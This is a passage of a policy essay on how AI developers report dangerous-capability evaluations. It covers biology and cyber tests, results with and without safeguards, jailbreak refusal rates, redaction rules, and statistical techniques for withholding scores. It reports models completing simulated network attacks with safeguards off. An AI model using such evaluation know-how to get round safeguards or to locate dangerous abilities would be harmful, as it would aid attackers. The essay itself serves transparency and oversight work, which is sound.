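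The evidence behind the grades is more useful here. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives the number of questions in several biology tests, and compares the model with 19 experts with doctorates on one test and 12 on another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 gives the size of its expert panels, nine biologists and two chemists. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological or chemical testing for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. It also found that companies' thresholds are rarely quantitative, which leaves the public little chance to judge what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The GPT-5.5 report is an exception because it compares some results with numerical thresholds OpenAI set beforehand. The gap that Reed and colleagues identified in 2025 has therefore closed only in part.

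### Strong scores and claims of safety

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers publish high scores on dangerous-capability tests and then conclude that their models are safe, without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not reached that point. Yet o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its threshold, or what results would have reached it.

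He found similar gaps in cybersecurity. OpenAI ruled out dangerous abilities partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. One of its systems solved 70% of the exercises, but OpenAI did not state what score would have been sufficient.

Stein-Perlman also argued that developers' elicitation was often poor, and that outsiders usually cannot tell how poor. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous abilities turned out to be right, but its tests had not been good evidence for it. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were striking, so they do not show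 how common the problem is.

In a comment on the post, one reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds by arguing that current tests do not require a model to remember things over a long project or to learn as it goes. A model that lacks these abilities may be of little practical use, which could explain why a model that beats experts on a question set is still not very dangerous. The same reader agreed that Anthropic should have been more open about its reasoning. If Anthropic held this view, it could have explained it in a paragraph without helping an attacker.

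Developers have made few direct replies to such criticism, but they seem to accept its principle in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum advises that valid assessments need proper elicitation, consistent procedures, suitable baselines and rigorous analysis. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by a team at Amazon, goes further. It recommends that evaluators of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons define in advance who the likely attackers are, what information they already have, and what size of effect would count as material. A developer that can define these things before a study can usually publish them afterwards.

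### Results with and without safeguards

Readers also need to know which safeguards were active to interpret a score. Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation got its 17 out of 20 (85%) from a version of the model without safeguards. The public version refuses 15 of the same tasks and solves 4 of the other 5, so it scores 20% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the developer leaves them out. All three percentages are correct, but the developer could make the model look much more or less capable by choosing which one to publish.

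When SecureBio compared a model with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 before the model's release, it had to correct for refusals, because those two refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of SecureBio's biology tests.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test their models with and without safeguards and report both results. The result without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. The result with safeguards shows how well the safeguards work. Different combinations of the two results lead to four different decisions.

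| | The public version refuses dangerous requests | The public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Low risk, even if users can download the model | Probably safe to release, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe to offer online, but not to download | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

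A reader who knows only that the public version refuses hazardous requests cannot tell whether the model would be safe to release for download. This missing information matters because such a release is often irreversible.

Tests with and without safeguards are both inexact. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a test with the safeguards in place shows only the minimum an attacker could get out of the model. Removing the safeguards can also make a model slightly worse at the task. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two of OpenAI's tests.

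Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025 and found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, and Anthropic reported only on a "low-refusal" version without defining the term. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, possibly because developers gave them no other access.

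Practice has changed since then, partly because developers now concede that some of their models are dangerous without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta concluded in 2026 that its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". A developer that concedes this has to show that its safeguards work, rather than explain why strong scores imply safety. The details of how it tested those safeguards are among the most useful things an attacker could read.

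### Which gaps safety can excuse

Under STREAM, when details are hazardous, developers may describe the threat model in general terms, black out most of a sample question and answer as long as the question's difficulty remains clear, and leave out elicitation details that they have shown to an outside body. The Canadian guidance suggests made-up sample questions and a description of how the evaluators built and checked the test.

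These allowances rarely justify leaving an item out. A developer that hides its prompts can still state how long its team worked on elicitation, whether the model had web access, and how many attempts it was given. An attacker learns little from these facts, but a reviewer can use them to spot a test in which the team made little effort to draw out the model's capabilities.

Results under different testing conditions are harder to publish safely. In one of STREAM's invented examples, adding software around the model, increasing the computing budget and choosing the best of five answers together raise the score from 47.3% to 63.7%. Publishing both scores lets readers see how much the result depends on effort, but it also reveals to attackers that the extra effort works. When the techniques are already well known, publishing the size of the gain without explaining how to achieve it is probably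 a fair compromise.

The risk of helping an attacker doesn't justify other omissions. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the number of questions, how closely the graders agreed, or the human experts' qualifications and scores. Stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion also gives away almost nothing. It shows roughly which side of the threshold the model fell on, but the conclusion already reveals that.

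A developer that withholds a model's score can't safely publish the uncertainty interval either, because readers may be able to work out the score from it. In a test of 20 tasks, for example, an interval from 64% to 95% fits only a score of 17. The experts' score does not have this problem, because it contains no information about the model.

The Canadian guidance divides information in much the same way. Evaluators should publish, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings of the model, the limits of the result including its statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. They may withhold dangerous test material, insights from attacks on the safeguards, and questions that might contaminate later models. The guidance does not require them to state what results would have changed the conclusion. This is a weakness, because a developer can publish everything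 on the list and still choose its interpretation after seeing the scores.

A developer may omit one of the harmless items without meaning to hide anything. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams contributing, and Reed and colleagues think some items may not have occurred to the companies. Readers can test this by asking for the missing item, since a developer that forgot to include the number of questions has no reason to refuse.

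## Leaving figures and passages out

Suppressing a figure is difficult because readers can often work it out from the ones around it. Agencies therefore treat suppression as two jobs, and the Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard S1* lists rules for deciding which table cells are sensitive separately from methods of protecting them.

### How agencies decide what is sensitive

The simplest rule is to require a minimum number of contributors. For example, an agency might withhold any total that comes from fewer than three firms. If only one firm contributes, the total is that firm's figure, and if two do, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's.

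A minimum count does not help when one firm is much larger than the rest, so agencies also use a dominance rule, which makes a total sensitive if the largest *n* firms produce more than *k* per cent of it. A third test, the p-percent rule, measures how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's output by subtracting its own from the total. If the total is *T* and the two largest firms produce *x*₁ and *x*₂, that estimate is too high by whatever the remaining firms produce. The total is sensitive if

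*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

Suppose three cement firms in a county produce 50, 48 and 2 thousand tonnes. The total of 100 passes a minimum count of three and a dominance rule that withholds totals only when a single firm contributes more than 75%. But the second firm can subtract its own 48 and get 52, which is within 4% of its rival's true output, so a p-percent rule with *p* set at 10 would withhold the total. Agencies usually keep the exact values of *k* and *p* secret, because a firm that knew them could narrow its estimate further.

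None of these rules would hide the 17 in the invented evaluation. Every cell has 20 tasks and each task counts once, so no task dominates. If an agency counted only the solved tasks as contributors, it would worry most about the cells with 3 and 4 solved tasks and least about the cell with 17. The rules are better suited to expert panels. Anthropic's panel for Claude Opus 4.7 included two chemists, and if the average of their two ratings were published, each could work out the other's rating.

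A developer needs a rule for hiding scores that is based on how high they are. It could, for example, hide any cell in which the model solved at least five more tasks than the experts did. The model beat the experts' 10 in three cells, with 12, 14 and 17, so this rule would hide only the 17. But anyone who knows the rule can infer from a blank cell that the hidden score is high. The agencies' rules mostly avoid this problem. An agency hides a cement total because few firms contribute to it, so a blank cell reveals little about whether output is high or low.

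### Hiding enough to protect one figure

Removing the sensitive figure is called primary suppression. If the developer removes only the 17 and prints the rest of the table, a reader can recover it by subtracting the other two stages from the domain B total (35 − 12 − 6 = 17). The stage 3 total gives the same answer (24 − 4 − 3 = 17).

The developer therefore has to hide more cells, a step agencies call secondary suppression. Hiding stage 1 of domain B stops readers from finding the 17 by subtracting along the row, but they can still find it from the stage 3 column, so the developer must also hide another cell in that column, such as stage 3 of domain A. Readers can then work out both extra cells from the totals for domain A and stage 1, unless the developer also hides stage 1 of domain A. To protect a single sensitive cell, the developer has to hide at least four cells in a rectangle, including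 the sensitive one.

| Tasks the model solved | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | hidden | 9 | hidden | 27 |
| Domain B | hidden | 6 | hidden | 35 |
| Domain C | 8 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 34 | 20 | 24 | 78 |

A reader can still limit the possibilities. Let *x* be the score in domain B at stage 3. The totals then fix the other hidden cells:

- domain B, stage 1 is 35 − 6 − *x*, or 29 − *x*
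- domain A, stage 3 is 24 − 3 − *x*, or 21 − *x*
- domain A, stage 1 is 27 − 9 − (21 − *x*), or *x* − 3

Every score must lie between 0 and 20, so the withheld score, *x*, cannot exceed 20. Since 29 − *x* cannot exceed 20 either, *x* is at least 9. The other two cells do not narrow this range. A reader therefore cannot be sure that the model beat the experts' 10 in that cell, although ten of the twelve possible values are above 10.

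Hiding a different rectangle of figures gives a worse result. If the developer hides stages 2 and 3 of domains B and C, and stage 3 of domain B is *x*, then stage 2 of domain B is 23 − *x*, stage 3 of domain C is 20 − *x*, and stage 2 of domain C is *x* − 12. The last figure cannot be negative, so *x* is at least 12. The reader can then tell that the model beat the experts, which is what the developer wanted to hide.

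Only four rectangles include the 17:

| Other cells hidden | Sum of their scores | Possible values of the 17 |
|---|---|---|
| A stage 1, A stage 3, B stage 1 | 30 | 9 to 20 |
| A stage 2, A stage 3, B stage 2 | 19 | 8 to 20 |
| C stage 1, C stage 3, B stage 1 | 23 | 9 to 20 |
| C stage 2, C stage 3, B stage 2 | 14 | 12 to 20 |

A program that minimized only the sum of the extra scores it hides would select the last row. Agencies avoid this mistake by also requiring a minimum amount of uncertainty around each sensitive figure. A developer would have to require that the range of possible scores extend both below and above the experts' scores.

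Hiding a sensitive score may not be enough, even if readers can only narrow it down to a wide range. In the table above, the two hidden scores in domain B add up to 29, so at least one of them is 15 or more. The higher of the two must be the highest score in the table, because each hidden score in domain A is lower than the one diagonally opposite it in domain B, and no visible score exceeds 9. An attacker who tried the two cells in random order would find the highest score in 1.5 tries on average, compared with two if told only that the model is strongest in domain B.

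The same table could mislead an ordinary reader. All five visible scores are below the experts' 10, so someone who skims it will probably conclude that the model is weaker than the experts everywhere. A reader has to do some subtraction to see that the model solved 47 of the 80 hidden tasks, or 59%, and an attacker has more reason to do it than most members of the public.

Hiding all six cells in domains A and B works better. The secret value could then be anything from 1 to 20, and the strongest cell could be in either domain. But this leaves the reader with only three scores and the totals. Suppression in official statistics can also remove a lot of harmless information to protect a few sensitive figures. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order names coarsening as its preferred method, according to PRB.

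Secondary suppression also has to cover every document that reports the same test. If an outside tester's report mentioned the 14 for domain A at stage 1, readers could recover the 17, because the two scores always differ by 3. Readers who learn any one of the four hidden scores can work out the other three. Someone therefore has to check each new document against the scores left out of earlier ones.

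### Company rules on redaction

Readers can sometimes deduce redacted words from the surrounding text, much as they can work out a missing figure in a table from the row total. Suppose a developer tests its model in domains A, B and C and blacks out the name of the one where it did best. If the report then says that the model fell short of the experts in A and C, readers can infer that the missing name is B.

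Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under section 3.5, Anthropic aims to minimise redactions in the public version of each risk report. It may redact to comply with the law or a contract, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general.

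The duty to disclose redactions was new in July, although Anthropic says its previous risk report already met it. The rule is useful because readers who can see a gap can at least ask about it. The limits on what Anthropic may redact are weaker. The policy's four reasons are only examples, and others may apply, so it doesn't rule out redacting something to avoid embarrassment. This section of the policy also covers only risk reports. Anthropic publishes many of its test results in system cards, where the policy does not require it to mark omissions.

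The policy also defines a "significantly redacted" report as one that leaves out so much important information that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic must seek an outside review of such a report only if it also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Heavy cuts to the results on biological weapons would not require a review on their own, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one.

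Anthropic redacted one incident in full from its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It had also given its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to the model's review, which Anthropic published, the redacted incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and the report could have included an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but the suggestion to rewrite the passage rather than cut it is sensible, since a developer can often describe what went wrong without the details that someone could exploit.

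The closest thing other developers have to a shared practice is the Frontier Model Forum's set of reporting tiers, which reflects preliminary thinking across its member companies. The Forum recommends, for instance, that a report on a question set include one sample question with any hazardous part, such as the name of the virus, redacted. It divides the contents of an evaluation into 18 categories and lists 8 that developers might share more or less widely depending on the result, including the models tested and the main findings. Footnotes add two more, the branch of biology and the participants' background. The Forum does not ask developers to mark what they have left out, so readers of a report that follows its advice may not know that anything is missing.

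### What the law lets developers withhold

Two American states have passed nearly identical rules. *California SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release a model, those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card.

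The California law permits only redactions needed to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, whereas Anthropic's list is open-ended. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of what it has redacted, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions later.

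The rule has a large gap, because the law requires only summaries. In the invented evaluation, the developer could write that its model solved 43% of the tasks and the experts 50%, without mentioning domain B. It would have withheld the 17 without redacting anything, so it would arguably have nothing to describe or justify. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A court would have to decide whether a true average could count as misleading.

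New York's law was originally stricter. The earlier version required large developers to give state officials access to unredacted copies of their safety protocols, and to commission an annual outside audit and publish a report of it with appropriate redactions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) drops both requirements and copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements,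 which could restore some of the officials' access.

In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to give regulators a full report on each model. They need to publish a version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public version can be a summary, and they may remove anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards, along with sensitive commercial information. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, the date given in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

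| | What developers may withhold from the public | What they must disclose about the gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Material covered by four listed reasons, and possibly others | That each redaction exists, with a brief reason where possible | Voluntary, in effect |
| California | Material covered by a closed list of reasons | Its character and justification, as far as secrecy allows | In force |
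| New York | The same as California | The same as California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | No explicit duty | Voluntary; the law behind it is in force |

These rules may change again. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Stan reports that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

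### When silence gives the answer away

The American laws and the EU Code let a developer decide what to withhold after seeing its results. If developers publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones, readers can treat a gap as a sign that the missing result was alarming.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out a general version of this argument in 1981. Suppose many developers run the same test of a dangerous ability, all scores from 0 to 20 are equally common, and every developer wants readers to believe its score is low. Each can publish its true score or stay silent. If all of them stay silent, readers will guess the average, 10, so developers with scores of 9 or less do better by publishing. The silent developers now have scores from 10 to 20, so readers raise their guess to 15, and developers with scores from 10 to 14 publish as well. The guess rises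 to 17.5, then 19, then 19.5. Eventually only developers with a score of 20 gain nothing by publishing, and their silence reveals their score exactly. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument depends on several conditions that AI evaluations only partly meet. Readers must know that the developer has a result. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological or chemical testing for DeepSeek's V4, so readers cannot tell whether the company got an alarming result or never ran a test. Published scores must also be truthful, or a developer with a bad score could invent a better one.

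Unravelling also requires that publishing do little harm. The most dangerous results fail this condition because publishing them may help attackers, so a responsible developer will withhold them even when readers assume the worst. Unravelling then stops partway. If developers withhold every score of 15 or more and publish the rest, readers can infer that a missing score in domain B at stage 3 is between 15 and 20. They do not learn the exact score, but they do learn that the model is far ahead of the experts at that stage in that domain.

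Readers often fail to draw the right conclusion when a report leaves out a result. In laboratory experiments by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no information were not suspicious enough of those who had withheld it. Attackers looking for a dangerous ability may well think harder about a gap than the average reader. If so, withholding only the alarming results would reassure the public more than it should while still giving attackers a useful hint.

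A missing result is harder to interpret when developers also withhold results that aren't alarming. Suppose 10 of every 100 results are alarming, and developers withhold all 10, along with 9 of the other 90 for commercial reasons. A reader who notices that a result is missing should then raise the chance that it is alarming from 10% to 10 in 19, or 53%.

Giving the true reason for a redaction can help an attacker. If one cell is blacked out and marked "public safety", an attacker can see where to look, which a "trade secret" label would not reveal. The California and New York laws allow for this by requiring developers to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, but this also lets a developer be vague without good reason. Statistical agencies face a similar problem in tables, and they print the same symbol for primary and secondary suppressions so that readers cannot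 tell which missing figure is the sensitive one.

### Deciding before the test

A developer can avoid most of this by deciding what to withhold before it runs the test. In the example with 100 results, 10 of them alarming, suppose the developer chose in advance to withhold half. About 5 of the 50 withheld results would be alarming, so the chance that any particular one was alarming would still be 10%, and readers would learn nothing from the gap. Lewis and colleagues also recommend deciding early for biological research.

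In the invented evaluation, the developer might judge that stage 3 is the most dangerous part of any project and announce beforehand that it will not publish stage 3 scores for any domain. It would then publish the six scores for stages 1 and 2 and the overall total of 78, but not the domain totals or the stage 3 total. A reader could work out that the model solved 24 stage 3 tasks altogether, but domain B's stage 3 score could be anything from 0 to 20. This leaves out three scores and four totals, and protects domain B's score of 17 much better than the rectangles do.

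The developer has to follow the rule even when the results are reassuring. If the model had solved 2 of the 20 tasks in domain B at stage 3, the developer would want to publish that figure to reassure people. But if it made that exception, readers would wonder why it had not made others, and unravelling would start again. The same problem arises if developers are more open about inability and less open once a model crosses a threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers would allow. This does little harm if the developer announces that its model has crossed the threshold, because the missing details then reveal nothing more about that. It is riskier if developers do this for individual domains or stages without an announcement, because a gap then shows which of them caused concern.

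No fixed rule is safe for every possible result. If the model had solved 55 of the 60 stage 3 tasks, the overall total would reveal that, and readers could work out that it scored at least 15 in each domain. A developer could reserve the right to withhold more in an emergency, but readers would learn something whenever it used that right. It could reduce the problem by publishing very little from the start, but the public would then learn less about harmless models too.

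A rule fixed in advance also doesn't show that the developer's summary is fair. With stage 3 hidden, the public would see no direct evidence against the claim that the model performs below expert level, so someone who had seen the missing scores would have to judge whether the claim was reasonable.

Developers could put their redaction rules in documents that existing laws already require. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to publish a justification within 30 days if they materially change it. It also forbids them to mislead anyone about whether they comply with it. The framework does not have to cover redactions. But if a developer included its redaction rule in the framework before testing, and then dropped the rule after an awkward result, it would probably have to explain the change publicly.

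## Publishing less detail: ranges, groups and thresholds

A developer that does not want to leave a gap in its results can publish a less precise figure instead of the exact one. This is called coarsening, and it is the US Commerce Department's preferred method. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by Desfontaines, gives the examples of an agency publishing a person's state instead of their county, or an age range instead of a date of birth. Unlike a gap, a coarse figure gives the reader some information, and it is accurate.

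Coarsening has four common forms.

| Form | What the publisher does | Example from official statistics | The 17 out of 20 in domain B at stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Moves each figure to the nearest multiple of some number | A town's population to the nearest hundred | 15, if rounded to the nearest 5 |
| Ranges | Gives only the band that a figure falls in | A firm with 50 to 99 employees | "15 to 20" |
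| Top-coding | Replaces every figure at or above a cap with the cap "or more" | An income of "$250,000 or more" | "10 or more", if the cap is the experts' score |
| Grouping | Adds several figures together and gives only the total | Output by state instead of by county | 35 out of 60 for domain B |

Rounding usually protects the least. Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation rounds all nine scores to the nearest 5. The 17 and the 14 for domain A at stage 1 both become 15, so an attacker cannot tell which is higher. But if the developer also prints the exact total of 35 for domain B, a reader can undo most of the rounding. The stage 1 score, printed as 10, is at most 12, and the stage 2 score, printed as 5, is at most 7. The stage 3 score is therefore at least 35 − 12 − 7 = 16. It is printed as 15, so it is at most 17 and must be 16 or 17. Rounding the total as well widens this range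 only slightly.

### Thresholds, levels and stand-ins

The least detailed statement in common use is whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares six companies' biological thresholds and finds that they share much the same core criterion, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

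The companies describe this help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum accepts that developers must judge for themselves how much help that means. The companies also chose different baselines. In May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

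Some companies use several levels. On Microsoft's scale at the time, a "medium" model gave an expert some help with a known threat, while a "critical" one could significantly lower the barriers for someone with little skill. Readers who learn the level know roughly what kind of person the model could help, but not with which agent or at which step. They also learn little about the evidence, because developers normally weigh several kinds of test together to decide the level. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

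Descriptions of the danger can also be general. The Forum lists the abilities that would suggest a model has crossed the biological threshold, such as helping someone acquire materials or troubleshoot a protocol, without naming an agent. This groups many specific weapons under one description.

Evaluators can also replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* used chemistry questions that are close to dangerous knowledge but mild enough not to set off a model's safety filters. It could therefore report the scores openly, from 45% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to between 70% and 75% for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. However, readers have to trust that a model's skill at the harmless task carries over to the dangerous one.

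### How the UK AI Security Institute reports its results

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after their release, often describes results by comparison with human experts. In an early post, the institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) reported that several models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. This comparison shows legislators that the models' knowledge is at a professional level, which a score such as 61% would not show without a human score beside it. It gives attackers almost no information about which topics the models know best.

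Comparing a model with experts hides its exact score only if the comparison is vague. If the developer in the invented evaluation wrote that its model scored 1.7 times as high as the experts in one cell, anyone who knew that the experts scored 50% could work out that the model scored 85%.

The institute gives more numbers for cybersecurity. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the tasks it rates as expert-level. That label describes the difficulty of the tasks, so the result does not show that the model outperforms experts. The institute also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Human hours are a good unit for a general reader. The average number of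 steps shows how close the model came to finishing without revealing which steps stopped it. An attacker who knew those steps could try to do them by hand.

The institute published results for a harder simulated network in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network belongs to a made-up company, so it is itself a stand-in. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has no weakness that the designers planted for a model to find. The main figures, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, are these:

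| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs in which the model succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | Does not apply |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | Does not apply |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that run, so it helps that the institute also gave the median cost, which was more than three times as high. The number of runs also matters, because twelve successes in twelve attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate, whereas three in three would give 44% to 100%.

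The institute could have published less detail about costs by saying only that each successful run typically cost less than $500. That would have been enough for an official who wanted to know whether a small criminal group could afford one. But it would have left out the 61% fall in median cost from one model to its successor, and defenders planning for next year need to know how fast the price is falling. An attacker gains little from reading "$168" instead of "less than $500".

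The institute is much less specific about what the models did. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the target as a company network whose design had passed a security review, and names no product or flaw. According to Constantin, the institute also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Readers learn what kind of work the models can do, but not what the models found.

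The institute also disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than intended. It called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports. Disclosing these limits changes what the 12 out of 12 means while giving attackers little help. A completion time for human attackers on the same network would also have been useful. Some press coverage compared the model's five hours with the institute's five months on the network, but Thesis9 points out that the institute spent those months building the test.

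Irregular, a private testing company that evaluated one of the same models, instead groups the real systems in its test by how hard it expects them to be. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores by difficulty would show an official how hard a challenge the model can solve without showing an attacker which types of system to target, as scores by system type would.

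### What an average hides

A reader who sees only the total from the invented evaluation, 78 out of 180, cannot rule out very high scores in some cells, because a model could reach that total with perfect scores in three of them. Publishing only the total hides the 85% score in domain B at stage 3 from both attackers and the officials whose job is to notice it.

Publishing subtotals may not help. If the developer groups the results by domain, the scores are 45%, 58% and 27%, and domain B stands out. If it groups them by stage, the scores are 57%, 33% and 40%, and stage 3 looks like a weakness even though it contains the model's best result. Both sets of figures are accurate, but a developer that chose between them after seeing the scores could choose the more reassuring one. It should therefore fix the grouping before the test.

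Averages for safeguards can mislead in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model would get the same average if it refused every request in nine of ten equal groups of jailbreaks and only 15% in the last, and an attacker needs only one method that works. Officials could use a breakdown by group to see whether such a weak spot exists, but attackers could use it to find the weak spot.

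A developer can reduce this conflict by publishing the exact value of the highest score while staying vague about which cell it belongs to. The table below compares several ways of publishing the nine scores. As before, the attacker is looking for the model's strongest cell and tries the most promising ones first.

| What the developer publishes | What an official learns | Attacker's average number of tries |
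|---|---|---|
| The overall total | The model is below expert level on average | 5 |
| Totals by stage | The model beats the experts at stage 1 and trails them at stages 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Totals by domain | The model beats the experts in domain B, by 58% to 50% | 2 |
| All nine cells, top-coded at 10, with no totals | The model matches or beats the experts in three named cells | 2 |
| The highest score and the number of cells at or above 10, with no locations | The model matches or beats the experts in three cells, and reaches 85% in one | 5 |
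| The full table | Everything | 1 |

Publishing the highest score without saying where it occurred gives an official the strongest evidence against a claim that a model is "below expert level", and it doesn't shorten an attacker's search. A census office would seldom want to publish a maximum, because it has to hide the size of the largest firm's output.

This approach has drawbacks. Someone who reads that the model reached 85% somewhere has more reason to start looking, which is an attention hazard, and the location is easier to guess if the test has only two or three cells. An official deciding which laboratories or suppliers need better protection also needs to know the location. The developer must also be careful about what else it publishes. If it included the domain totals, readers could rule out domain C, because its total of 16 cannot include a score of 17.

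### Subtracting one report from another

Publishing several totals may be unsafe even when each would be safe on its own. The economist Nathan Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation, used breweries to explain the dilemma for official statistics. If a county has only two breweries, each owner could work out the other's staff number from a combined figure, but someone thinking of opening a brewery there would learn much less about the local market from a figure for the whole state.

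*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) extends the example to show that coarse figures can also reveal the secret. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency publishes no figure for any single company, only the total staff of the beer businesses in each town and the county's total staff in brewing and in bottling.

Suppose the North Bend brewery employs 30 people and the North Bend bottler 10, while the South Bend brewery employs 20 and the South Bend bottler 15. The published totals are then 40 and 35 for the towns, and 50 and 25 for the trades. These four totals do not reveal any company's exact headcount, because they would be the same if the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler each had one more worker and the other two companies each had one fewer.

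But the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are also the county's two publicly owned beer businesses. If the total for publicly owned businesses, 45 in this case, is published too, a reader can work out the figures for all four companies, even though every published total covers two. Adding the publicly owned total to the brewing total and subtracting the South Bend total gives 50 + 45 − 35 = 60. The South Bend companies cancel out and the North Bend brewery is counted twice, so it employs 30 people. The other three figures follow by subtraction.

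This is differencing, and an AI developer and an outside tester could cause it without meaning to. Suppose the developer publishes the overall score of 78 out of 180. An auditor checks the same results, decides that one cell is too dangerous to include, and publishes 61 out of 160 for the remaining eight. Anyone can subtract one from the other:

- tasks solved: 78 − 61 = 17
- tasks attempted: 180 − 160 = 20

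The auditor's omission lets readers work out the missing score. If the report lists the eight cells it covers, readers can also tell which cell the 17 belongs in.

Publishing whole percentages doesn't solve the problem. The developer would publish 43%, which fits only 77 or 78 tasks, and the auditor 38%, which fits only 60 or 61, so the missing score must be between 16 and 18. Rounding to the nearest 5% works better. The figures become 45% and 40%, and the missing score could be anything from 10 to 20. Even then, readers can tell that the model at least matched the experts.

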